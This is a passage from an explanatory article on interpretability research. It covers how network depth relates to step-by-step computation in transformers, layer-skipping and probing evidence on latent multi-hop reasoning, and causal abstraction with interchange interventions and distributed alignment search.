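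### The same outputs without the steps

A shallow network can still match the deep one if it is large enough. Telgarsky cites Cybenko's classical 1989 proof that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, a property called universal approximation. For ten compositions of m, a layer of 1,024 units is enough for an exact match, with one unit bending at each multiple of 1/1,024 from 0 upwards.

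The two networks then agree on every input, but they support different causal claims. On the input 0.3, the deep network's successive results are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, ending at 0.8. If we overwrite the fifth result with 0.5, the sixth becomes 1, the seventh becomes 0, and the output is 0. The shallow network has no fifth result to overwrite, since every unit receives x directly and feeds the output directly.

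A probe could read the fifth result from the shallow network without error, even though the network never computes the tenth result from the fifth. The function after five compositions bends only at multiples of 1/32, and the shallow layer has a separate unit that bends at each of these points, so some weighted sum of the units equals the fifth result.

These theorems show that a compact, deep solution can be built, but not that training will find it or that ordinary tasks resemble this function. After ten compositions, changing the input by about 0.001 can move the output from 0 to 1. Telgarsky also acknowledges that the proof covers only a special family of functions.

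### How many layers a transformer needs

For transformers, the question is how depth must grow with the length of the text. One useful task is to track where five objects end up after a series of shuffles. Following the shuffles one at a time takes one step per shuffle. But we can also combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes three rounds for eight shuffles and ten for 1,024.

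Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language if its depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass over the text. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can recognise all regular languages at every length. Making the model wider instead would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the length. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps, but a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the length is not enough.

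Real texts have limited length, so a fixed number of layers may be enough in practice. The construction needs 4 log₂ n + 5 layers for a text of n tokens, with the logarithm rounded up. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a 32-layer model could handle 107 tokens, but with the rounding that their theorem requires, 32 layers are guaranteed to be enough for only 64 tokens, and 80 layers for about 262,000.

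They prove a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. Solving it resembles following a chain of inferences. A transformer with 32 layers can solve it for 128 points, but the construction also adds a blank token for every triple of points, over two million in all. The result shows what 32 layers can do in principle, but it is only weak evidence of how a model handles an ordinary prompt.

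Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on the shuffling task, using 100 million sequences, and recorded the longest sequence that each model handled with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. At 24 layers, the fitted line gives a length of about 310 shuffles. When they kept the depth at 6 and doubled the width instead, the length grew by only about 7 shuffles.

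The trained models do seem to use depth here. But the conditions were favourable, because the training data included the correct arrangement after every shuffle and the researchers took the best of several runs for each size. The scaling also doesn't show that the models combine shuffles in pairs, since the depth required by another method could grow at a similar rate.

### Skipping a layer and measuring the later updates

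Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which rarely labels every intermediate result. Deeper models generally do better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the benchmark scores of 132 open models even after controlling for width. They then asked whether deeper models compose more results or spread the same work over more layers.

Their main experiment skips one layer and measures how much each later layer's update changes:

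relative change = size of (normal update − update after the skip) / size of normal update.

With the two doubling layers from the previous section, skipping the first layer lowers the second layer's update from 2 to 1, a relative change of 0.5. If the second layer always added 1 instead, the relative change would be 0, because its update wouldn't depend on the first layer.

They applied this mainly to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random math word problems from GSM8K. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest change over all token positions and problems, because a model might use deep computation only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later updates a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though those layers mattered just as much for the current prediction.

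Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. The updates, especially those from attention, became smaller relative to the hidden state. They also began to point in the same direction as the hidden state, after mostly opposing it in the layers just before. Csordás and colleagues read this as a move from erasing information to strengthening what is already there.

A further test skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. The architecture explains part of this decline, because a late layer has few attention steps above it to carry its result to later tokens. But it doesn't explain why the drop is so sharp near the middle.

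Ten problems are a small sample and could easily have missed a computation that the model depends on only rarely. Keeping the largest effect also makes the measurements sensitive to a single unusual token. The weak effects in the second half are more convincing as a result, because one strong dependence anywhere in the sample would have shown up.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens is another way to examine the second half. It applies the model's final normalisation and output table directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "Paris" gets the highest score at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the hidden state there already favours "Paris" in the format that the output table uses.

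Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final ones. From around the middle of the model, the probabilities began to approach their final values, and the top five tokens increasingly matched the final top five. This supports their view that the second half mainly refines the current prediction.

The logit lens can miss information that a hidden state holds in a form the output table isn't suited to. The table is suited to the last hidden state, so it may give John Lennon's name a low score even when an early state already identifies him in a way that later layers can use. A poor early prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

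### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in successive steps, we might expect later steps to take place in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state at one token and layer with an average state. If this no longer changes the answer from some layer onwards, the model has finished using that token by then. In their arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers needed for later steps didn't matter for longer than the others. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

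They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Across 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They concluded that the models use the same amount of depth for easy and hard questions.

The flat score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the average depth of the work stays the same. More steps could still fit into the same range of layers. Suppose a two-step question relies equally on layers 10 and 30, and a four-step question relies equally on layers 10, 17, 23 and 30. The depth score is 20 for both. The token-by-token tests address the question more directly, but they cover only a few examples.

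Their last comparison used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, and found that layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. They interpret this as a sign that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. We would also expect this pattern if both models simply move from representing the input to representing the next token. The larger model could also hold new intermediate results in the part of its state that the linear map fails to predict. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of models.

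Qwen 3 32B behaved differently from Llama. Its early layers seemed to depend little on one another's results at earlier tokens. The model combined information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40, mostly in a single layer.

### When the bridging fact comes too late

Two-step factual questions allow a more direct test, because we know what the intermediate result should be. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The intermediate result, John Lennon, never appears in the prompt.

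Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 such questions. They removed those that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, for example if it produced "Yoko Ono" when given only "the spouse of Imagine". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could supply each fact separately.

The hidden states were read with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt that asks the model to describe something. If the model describes John Lennon, the state counts as containing information about him. The table gives the first layer, on average, at which each event could be detected in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

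| Event | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging fact readable at the last token of "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information detected moving to the last token of the prompt | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer readable at the last token of the prompt | 13.5 | 17.2 |

For the correct answers, the events occur in the order a step-by-step account predicts, but for the wrong ones, information seems to leave "Imagine" before the bridging fact is ready. Each average includes only the questions where the method detected the event. The method detected the bridging fact in 46% of the questions in each group.

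The bridging fact came clearly later for wrong answers than for right ones in only three of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested. In the other three, the difference was half a layer or less, and in two of those the fact came earlier for wrong answers.

These results are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers depend only weakly on one another. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the bridging fact became readable at layer 27.1 on average and the final answer at layer 30.7. Both are in the first half of the 80-layer model, where skipping a layer does change later updates.

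Biran and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and copied the state back to an earlier layer at the same token. The model then applies its early layers to that state, and those layers may store the fact needed for the second step. For instance, if only layer 9 can retrieve Lennon's spouse, but the hidden state first identifies Lennon at layer 12, then layer 9 has already run.

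This intervention, called back-patching, repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. The experiment shows that the model's existing layers can often produce the right answer when given a state from a later layer, but not how often the model originally failed because it computed that state too late.

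### Answers that appear before the bridging fact

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the first bridging fact in a longer question often doesn't appear at an earlier layer than the final answer. It should appear earlier if models solve these questions one step at a time. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps, using only those where the model had correctly answered both the full question and each separate step. The table shows the average first layer at which each item became readable in Llama 3 8B.

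| Steps in the question | First bridging fact, at the subject's last token | Final answer, at the prompt's last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the order reversed only for four-step questions. But the answer also came first in more than a third of the two-step questions where Liu and colleagues could read both items, so their statement that they saw no inversion with two steps is true only of the averages. The effect was weaker in GPT-J-6B, their other model, where the final answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridging fact at layer 5.4.

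Some of the early readings may be accidental. Liu and colleagues note that states from shallow layers can lead Patchscopes to produce common countries or cities at random, and a chance match would count as the first appearance. When they kept only the outputs most similar to the original question, the inversion for four-step questions remained in Llama 3 8B, but under one of the two filters the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

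Patchscopes can also place the bridging fact at too early a layer, because the second run may retrieve the fact itself. If a state contains only the song title, the layers that process the describing prompt may retrieve John Lennon from it, even though the original run hadn't yet done so at that layer. The layer numbers depend on the questions too, since the same method on the same model gave 8.9 for the bridging fact in one study of two-step questions and 4.6 in the other.

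Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related facts in the early layers, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For example, given a question ending in "the capital of the country", a model might recall likely capitals before it has identified the country. They describe this early recall as an intuition-like signal that can influence the choice of answer.

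They tested the early answer's influence by copying states from a run with a corrupted subject into a normal run, one token and layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, changing the early states at the last token affected the answer much less than changing those at the subject, so the early answer was readable but contributed little to the output. In GPT-J, changing the early states at the last token had more effect than changing those at the subject, especially on longer questions. The early answer therefore seems to matter less in Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion.

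### When a readable fact is also used

A model doesn't necessarily answer a two-step question in two steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applied the logit lens to two-step tasks in Llama 3 3B. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the paper found no readable trace of the director, even when the answer was correct. Other reading methods and interventions supported this difference between the two tasks.

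They suggest that a model can learn some combined relations directly. The direct pattern was more common in tasks where adding one fixed list of numbers to the input's initial state brought it close to the final answer's representation. This closeness explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. The presence of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy, so the model seems able to answer well with or without it.

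Direct recall may help explain why a model that can answer each step separately can still fail to combine them. In the same study, Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose steps it could answer separately, depending on the task. Across the Llama 3 family, the failure rate on four representative tasks fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models differ in width as well as depth, so this improvement can't be attributed to extra layers alone.

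Within a single run, a model can use information at one token position but not at another where a probe can still read it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name. Merin replaced the part of a hidden state that encodes the country with the same part from a question about another city. At the city's last token, this changed the answer to match the new country 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but Merin's interventions there had no effect, even when they replaced the whole state. Such interventions must have an effect at some point before the model outputs its answer, because the answer eventually depends on the state at that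 final position.

The representation of the country was thus an intermediate cause at one token and an unused copy at another. Someone using only the probe would probably have chosen the wrong place.

Failing to read a value is no more reliable as evidence than succeeding. Merin also changed a single digit in a math problem and looked for traces of it at the end of the prompt. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit revealed it with average accuracies of 79% to 88% in three of four models. An ordinary probe reached at most 27%, compared with 10% for guessing. Even an irrelevant colour word left a trace. A probe for a supposedly computed result may therefore be detecting the inputs from which one could compute it.

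The evidence for step-by-step computation is weaker in arithmetic than in factual recall. Merin used problems such as b = 3 + 2 and a = 4 + b, and had the model give a directly. Replacing the states at all five token positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, at every layer, produced the answer that a different b would imply in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at one of the original numbers did so in 88% to 90% of pairs. The models don't seem to carry b forward as a separate value in these problems, although a probe can partly read it at the end of the prompt.

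Some positive evidence comes from a model that handles both images and text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) shows the model a national flag and asks, for example, which administrative division contains that country's capital. Changing the components related to the country could redirect the final answer, as a step-by-step account predicts. Changing the components for the capital as well gave better control over the answer. The model may have had another route to the capital, or the first intervention may have only partly changed the model's representation of the country. The experiment covered only 40 suitable questions.

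### Running the same layers again

Back-patching suggests that a model might benefit from using its early layers a second time. Looped transformers do this by design, running one block of layers repeatedly. The repeated triangle map shows why this could work, since a network can compute all ten compositions with the same two-unit step.

Csordás and colleagues trained standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that shares its layers in this way, from scratch on arithmetic. In the four examples they examined, all the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT. The fixed depth they found in large language models is therefore not inevitable in transformers. Training also affected MoEUT's accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems than it had trained on. It was right 63% of the time if it had learned only the answers, and 36% if it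 had also learned to predict the text of the questions. When they trained an existing Llama model further on arithmetic, they found little change in how it processed individual problems.

Other designs let a model take intermediate steps in its hidden states before writing an answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies one such design, CODI, on polynomial problems in which each step depends on the one before. In short problems, CODI formed the expected intermediate values. In problems with four or more steps, most of these values were no longer detectable. Mainly a value near the end of the calculation remained, and the last input reached the answer by a separate, direct route. Giving CODI room for intermediate steps therefore didn't ensure that it took each one.

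Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model, runs its layers up to four times. Merin reports that the model's accuracy on GSM8K without written steps rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain comes in the second loop, which also improves results on tests without arithmetic, so the gain may not come from doing more steps of the calculation. Merin also found an internal signal that tracks an intermediate sum, but it was too weak to settle whether Ouro uses the sum. Changing the signal altered the answer in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random change.

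## When does a simpler algorithm count as what the network does?

Suppose a network always adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the right sum for every input, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which of them describes it, if either does.

Interventions can distinguish the two procedures. On the input (1, 3, 5), the first procedure computes 1 + 3 = 4, then adds 5 to get 9. The Stanford AI Lab uses this procedure as an example and replaces the 4 with 9, the value the same step gives on (4, 5, 6), which changes the result to 9 + 5 = 14. The second procedure instead computes 3 + 5 = 8, and replacing the 8 with 5 + 6 = 11 changes the result to 1 + 11 = 12. If we copy part of the network's hidden state from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5) and the output is 14, we have some evidence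 that this part holds the sum of the first two numbers.

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a general test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give the same results under matching interventions.

### The condition

The test treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. We match each variable of the algorithm to its own group of network variables and give a rule that translates the group's numbers into the variable's value. We may leave some network variables unmatched. With L for the network and H for the algorithm, Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as

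τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Run(L_i) stands for all the values in the network when we run it under the intervention i. The function τ translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. For every intervention that has a translation, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

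An algorithm can agree with a network on every ordinary input and still not count as what the network does. One example is a network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, then halves their total. The paper presents the network as implementing a simple algorithm that checks whether x1 is at least as large as x2, then returns x1 if so and x2 otherwise. It matches the check to the first two hidden numbers.

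However, this matching doesn't satisfy the condition. On the input (5, 1), the first two hidden numbers are 4 and 0. If we copy them into the run on (2, 3), the network outputs (4 + 0 + 5)/2 = 4.5. If we make the matching change in the algorithm, setting its comparison result to "the first number is larger", it returns 2. The outputs differ because the hidden numbers also hold the size of the difference between the inputs, which the network's next step uses and the algorithm doesn't.

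### An equality test in numbers

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for which the condition does hold. The task, which psychologists have used to study reasoning in children and animals, is to say whether two pairs are alike in being both equal or both unequal. The algorithm has three steps:

- B1 = whether x1 equals x2
- B2 = whether x3 equals x4
- C = whether B1 equals B2

The network has two hidden layers of four numbers each. Its weights are the multipliers in these formulas:

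- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4)

The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. As in the two-input network from the first section, h1 + h2 is the distance between the numbers in the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the distance in the second. The formula for y simplifies to

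y = ReLU(0.01 × larger distance − 1.99 × smaller distance).

If only one pair is equal, the smaller distance is 0 and y is positive. If both pairs are equal, y is 0. If both pairs are unequal, each with a distance of 1, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so y is again 0. The last two weights must be negative, because +0.99 would make this sum 1.98 and give the wrong answer.

We match B1 to h1 and h2 together and count B1 as true if h1 equals h2. We match B2 to h3 and h4 in the same way, and C to y. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer. The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention that copies h1 and h2 from the second run into the first.

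| Run | Input | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Network's answer | B1, B2 and C in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | false, true, false |
| Source | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | true, false, false |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | true, true, true |

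Neither input produces "yes" on its own, but the algorithm correctly predicts "yes" for the combination. Its predictions are also correct for all 256 pairs of inputs made of zeros and ones. After the copying, the later layers receive the source's first distance and the base's second distance, and they output "yes" exactly when both are 0 or both are 1.

The result depends on the matching. If we match B1 to h1 alone and copy only that number, the network and the algorithm agree on just 176 of the 256 pairs, because h2 still carries information about the base input.

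The answer also depends on which states we allow. If we set h1 and h2 both to 1, which no input does, the first pair counts as equal under the matching rule, but the later layers add the two numbers and treat the pair as unequal. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this conflict by limiting this kind of abstraction to states that the network reaches on actual inputs. The range of inputs matters too. On (0, 1, 0, 200), both pairs are unequal, but y is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01 and the network outputs "no".

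### What a score of 90% leaves unexplained

Trained networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the score is ordinary accuracy.

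A network can get every ordinary answer right and still score below 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that says "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1:

- h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2
- the answer is "yes" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8

The natural algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then checks whether both are 1. Suppose we match the first stored input to h1 and the second to h2. Copying h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "no", but the same swap in the algorithm outputs "yes".

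This is the only disagreement among the 16 combinations of base and source for h1, so the score is 15/16, or about 94%. The matching is still wrong, because h1 mixes both inputs. Even a number with no effect on the network's output would score 75% here, because in 12 of the 16 cases the algorithm predicts no change from the base run's answer.

A score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant part of the network would score on the same tests. If the algorithm predicts no change in nine out of ten tests, an irrelevant part could also score 90%. The score also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated on one kind of input. If the algorithm fails every time on one kind of input, it doesn't explain any of the network's decisions about such inputs. We can't tell from the average whether a particular decision belongs to the 90% or the 10%, and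 the disagreements don't show what the network does instead.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that fits the equality algorithm except that it treats one particular unequal pair as equal. A longer algorithm that includes this exception would fit perfectly. They see a case for keeping the simpler algorithm, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair and may be more useful for prediction. That seems reasonable for a general summary of the network, but we need the exception to explain the network's answer for that pair.

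### Finding a variable by rotating the hidden state

The last example has a simple remedy. We can re-express the hidden state with two new numbers:

- z1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2
- z2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2

This rotates the axes by 20 degrees. Apart from rounding, z1 equals x1 and z2 equals x2. If we copy z1 instead of h1 and then convert back to h1 and h2, the network and the algorithm agree in all 16 cases. An invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in this way is called an alignment map.

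In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many of the rotated numbers should hold each variable.
2. Make pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the output that each interchange should produce.
3. Rotate the hidden states, copy the chosen numbers from source to base, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
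4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the outputs closer to the algorithm's, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

The learned rotation should then be tested on pairs that were not used to find it, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many numbers to use for each variable.

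Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a network with three hidden layers that they had trained on the equality task. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly but store different intermediate values. The table gives the best scores in the first layer, next to those from a search that matched variables to groups of neurons without rotation.

| What the algorithm stores | With a learned rotation | Groups of neurons |
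|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The search can fail, since it found no good match for the third algorithm. The high scores are somewhat inflated, because they were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation and are the best of three attempts. In untrained networks with random weights, the search could not raise the score when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide network. With no limits on the alignment map, even a perfect score can be trivial, as the next section explains.

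A perfect score can also make it seem that a network has completed a step when it has only gathered the step's inputs. In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". With a suitable rotation, layer 9 matched this algorithm with a score of 1.00.

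But they could split the part that seemed to hold the relation between the words into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. Copying both words from another input also copies any relation between them, so the interchange works whether or not the network has computed the relation yet. In the equality network, the same attempt to recover the first object from the stored relation scored about 0.51, close to chance, so that network does seem to have computed the relation by its first layer.

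### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used these methods to choose between two accounts of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model represents months and weekdays as points on a circle. It might therefore move around the circle from August to February in one step, or it might compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

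They tested questions about months, weekdays and hours, along with ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. For moves of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. For each task, they trained a separate alignment search at the last token of the prompt to look for the starting item, the distance to move and the answer.

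The timing was similar in all the tasks. For the three cyclic tasks, interventions just before the feedforward part of layer 18 could change the starting item or the distance with over 95% accuracy. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer "December". Just after the feedforward part, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the score for the answer reached 100%, so the model seems to combine the two inputs in that part of the layer.

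This doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since a move around the circle could also happen in layer 18. So Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the hidden state that represents the answer from one task to another. If the model normally converts a sum into a month, copying this part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make it output "February". The copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each cyclic task. For months, it did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

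The reverse transfer, copying the state from a month question into an addition prompt, is more informative. It produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if we also count answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt. If the model had moved directly around a circle of twelve months, we would not expect the copied state to distinguish them.

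The experiment also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model probably added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in the feedforward part of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total there, that do most of the adding. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that part to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A cycle of 2 tracks whether the sum is even, and a cycle of 10 tracks its last digit. No group had a cycle of 7, 12 or 24, which weekdays, months and hours would need.

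Together, these results are good evidence for the two-step account, at least in this model and for questions that move forward in time. The evidence is much better for the first step than for the second. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February, and the transfers between tasks failed often enough that the model may sometimes reach an answer another way.

### Predicting new cases

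*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses the same approach to study how a language model does a less mathematical task, keeping track of beliefs. It states the hypothesis as an algorithm, predicts the algorithm's answer after an interchange, and checks whether the model gives the same answer after the same interchange. Each match is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

An algorithm is more useful if it also predicts what a network will do on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has learned the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the original test didn't show a general ability to judge sameness.

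They describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) that supports this use in language models. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two others, and the prices may be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Locating the relevant variables in a model helped predict whether it would answer such variants correctly. Roughly, the models succeeded when they fitted the new input into an algorithm they already used.

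### Steps that share a layer or span several

An algorithm's steps needn't correspond to layers one for one. In the hand-built equality network, B1 and B2 share the first hidden layer, while the single step from them to C spans the second hidden layer and the output. In Llama, one feedforward part does most of the addition, but the conversion to a month happens somewhere in later layers. A circular arrangement of the answers didn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

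A value can also stay available over several layers of a residual network. In Llama, the distance to move reaches the last token at around layer 15, and the model uses it at layer 18. An alignment search may then find the same variable at each layer in this range, so the variable can't be assigned to a single layer.

The order of the layers limits the matching when one variable depends on another. Changing B1 can change C, so the network must compute the part that holds C from the part that holds B1. If both were parts of one hidden state, overwriting the first would leave the second unchanged, and the condition for causal abstraction would fail. B1 and B2 don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in either order. The same algorithm would describe equally well a different network that compares the second pair in its first layer, carries the first pair along unchanged, and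 compares that pair in its second layer.

Liu and colleagues found that a final answer can be readable before the fact it supposedly depends on. This is compatible with a step-by-step algorithm if the early trace of the answer has no effect on the output, because causal abstraction restricts only the states that the later computation uses. To show that the model skips the step, we would have to change the intermediate fact wherever the model represents it and find that the answer stays the same.

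## Can one network be given several conflicting causal accounts?

The sequence of steps in a network is never unique. Between any two layers, we can insert an invertible function P followed by its inverse, and the two cancel out:

f_2(f_1(x)) = f_2(P⁻¹(P(f_1(x)))).

We can insert any invertible function P, followed by its inverse P⁻¹, between a network's first and second layers without changing the output for any input. If we treat P as the end of the first layer and P⁻¹ as the start of the second, we get a new chain with different hidden states. There are infinitely many choices of P, so every network has infinitely many such chains.

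The small comparison network from the first section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. Suppose P replaces h1 and h2 with their sum and difference:

- s = h1 + h2
- d = h1 − h2

The output is now s. The second step of the original chain adds two numbers to get the distance between the inputs, whereas the first step of the new chain already produces that distance and the second step copies it.

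Both chains give the same result for any complete hidden state, because each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. They differ in what counts as changing a single variable. On the input (1, 0), s and d are both 1. Setting h1 to 0 and leaving h2 alone changes both s and d to 0. Setting s to 0 and leaving d alone makes h1 equal 0.5 and h2 equal −0.5, a value ReLU can never output. The effect of changing one variable while holding the rest fixed therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the hidden state.

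The computer stores h1 and h2, not s and d, which favours the original chain as a record of the program. But single neurons in a trained network rarely match the variables of an algorithm, so alignment searches rotate the hidden state before looking for a match. Anyone who allows this has already accepted variables that the computer doesn't store, and needs a reason other than storage to accept some and reject others.

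### A circuit that already has the answer

A change of variables can also turn an unused value into a cause. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second circuit for the equality-of-pairs task. In the two-stage algorithm, B1 and B2 record whether each pair is equal, and C records whether B1 equals B2. The second circuit has the same inputs but different steps:

- D1 = whether x1 equals x2
- D2 = whether the pairs are alike, computed directly from all four inputs
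- C = D2

D2 is already the final answer, and C copies it. D1 affects nothing.

Yet this circuit translates exactly into the two-stage one and back. B1 equals D1, and B2 is true exactly when D1 equals D2, because the second pair has the same status as the first if the pairs are alike and the opposite status if they are not. The table shows both sets of variables on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair is equal.

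| Change to the second circuit | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | false | true | false | false |
| Set D1 to false | false | false | false | true | false |
| Set D1 to false and make D2 record whether x3 differs from x4 | false | true | false | false | true |

The last row corresponds to setting B1 to false in the two-stage circuit. In the second circuit, the same change requires giving D2 a new function. Setting D1 alone is a simple change in the second circuit, but it amounts to changing both B1 and B2 in the two-stage circuit. So the stored result of the first comparison affects the answer in one account but not the other, and each account is correct about its own interventions.

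Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that the second circuit implements the two-stage algorithm. On their theory, the answer depends on which translations we allow. They argue that if we allow this one, "the first pair is equal" can only be represented by an operation on the circuit, such as the one in the last row, rather than by a set of the circuit's states. This seems a serious drawback, because D1 is just an unused record in an ordinary run.

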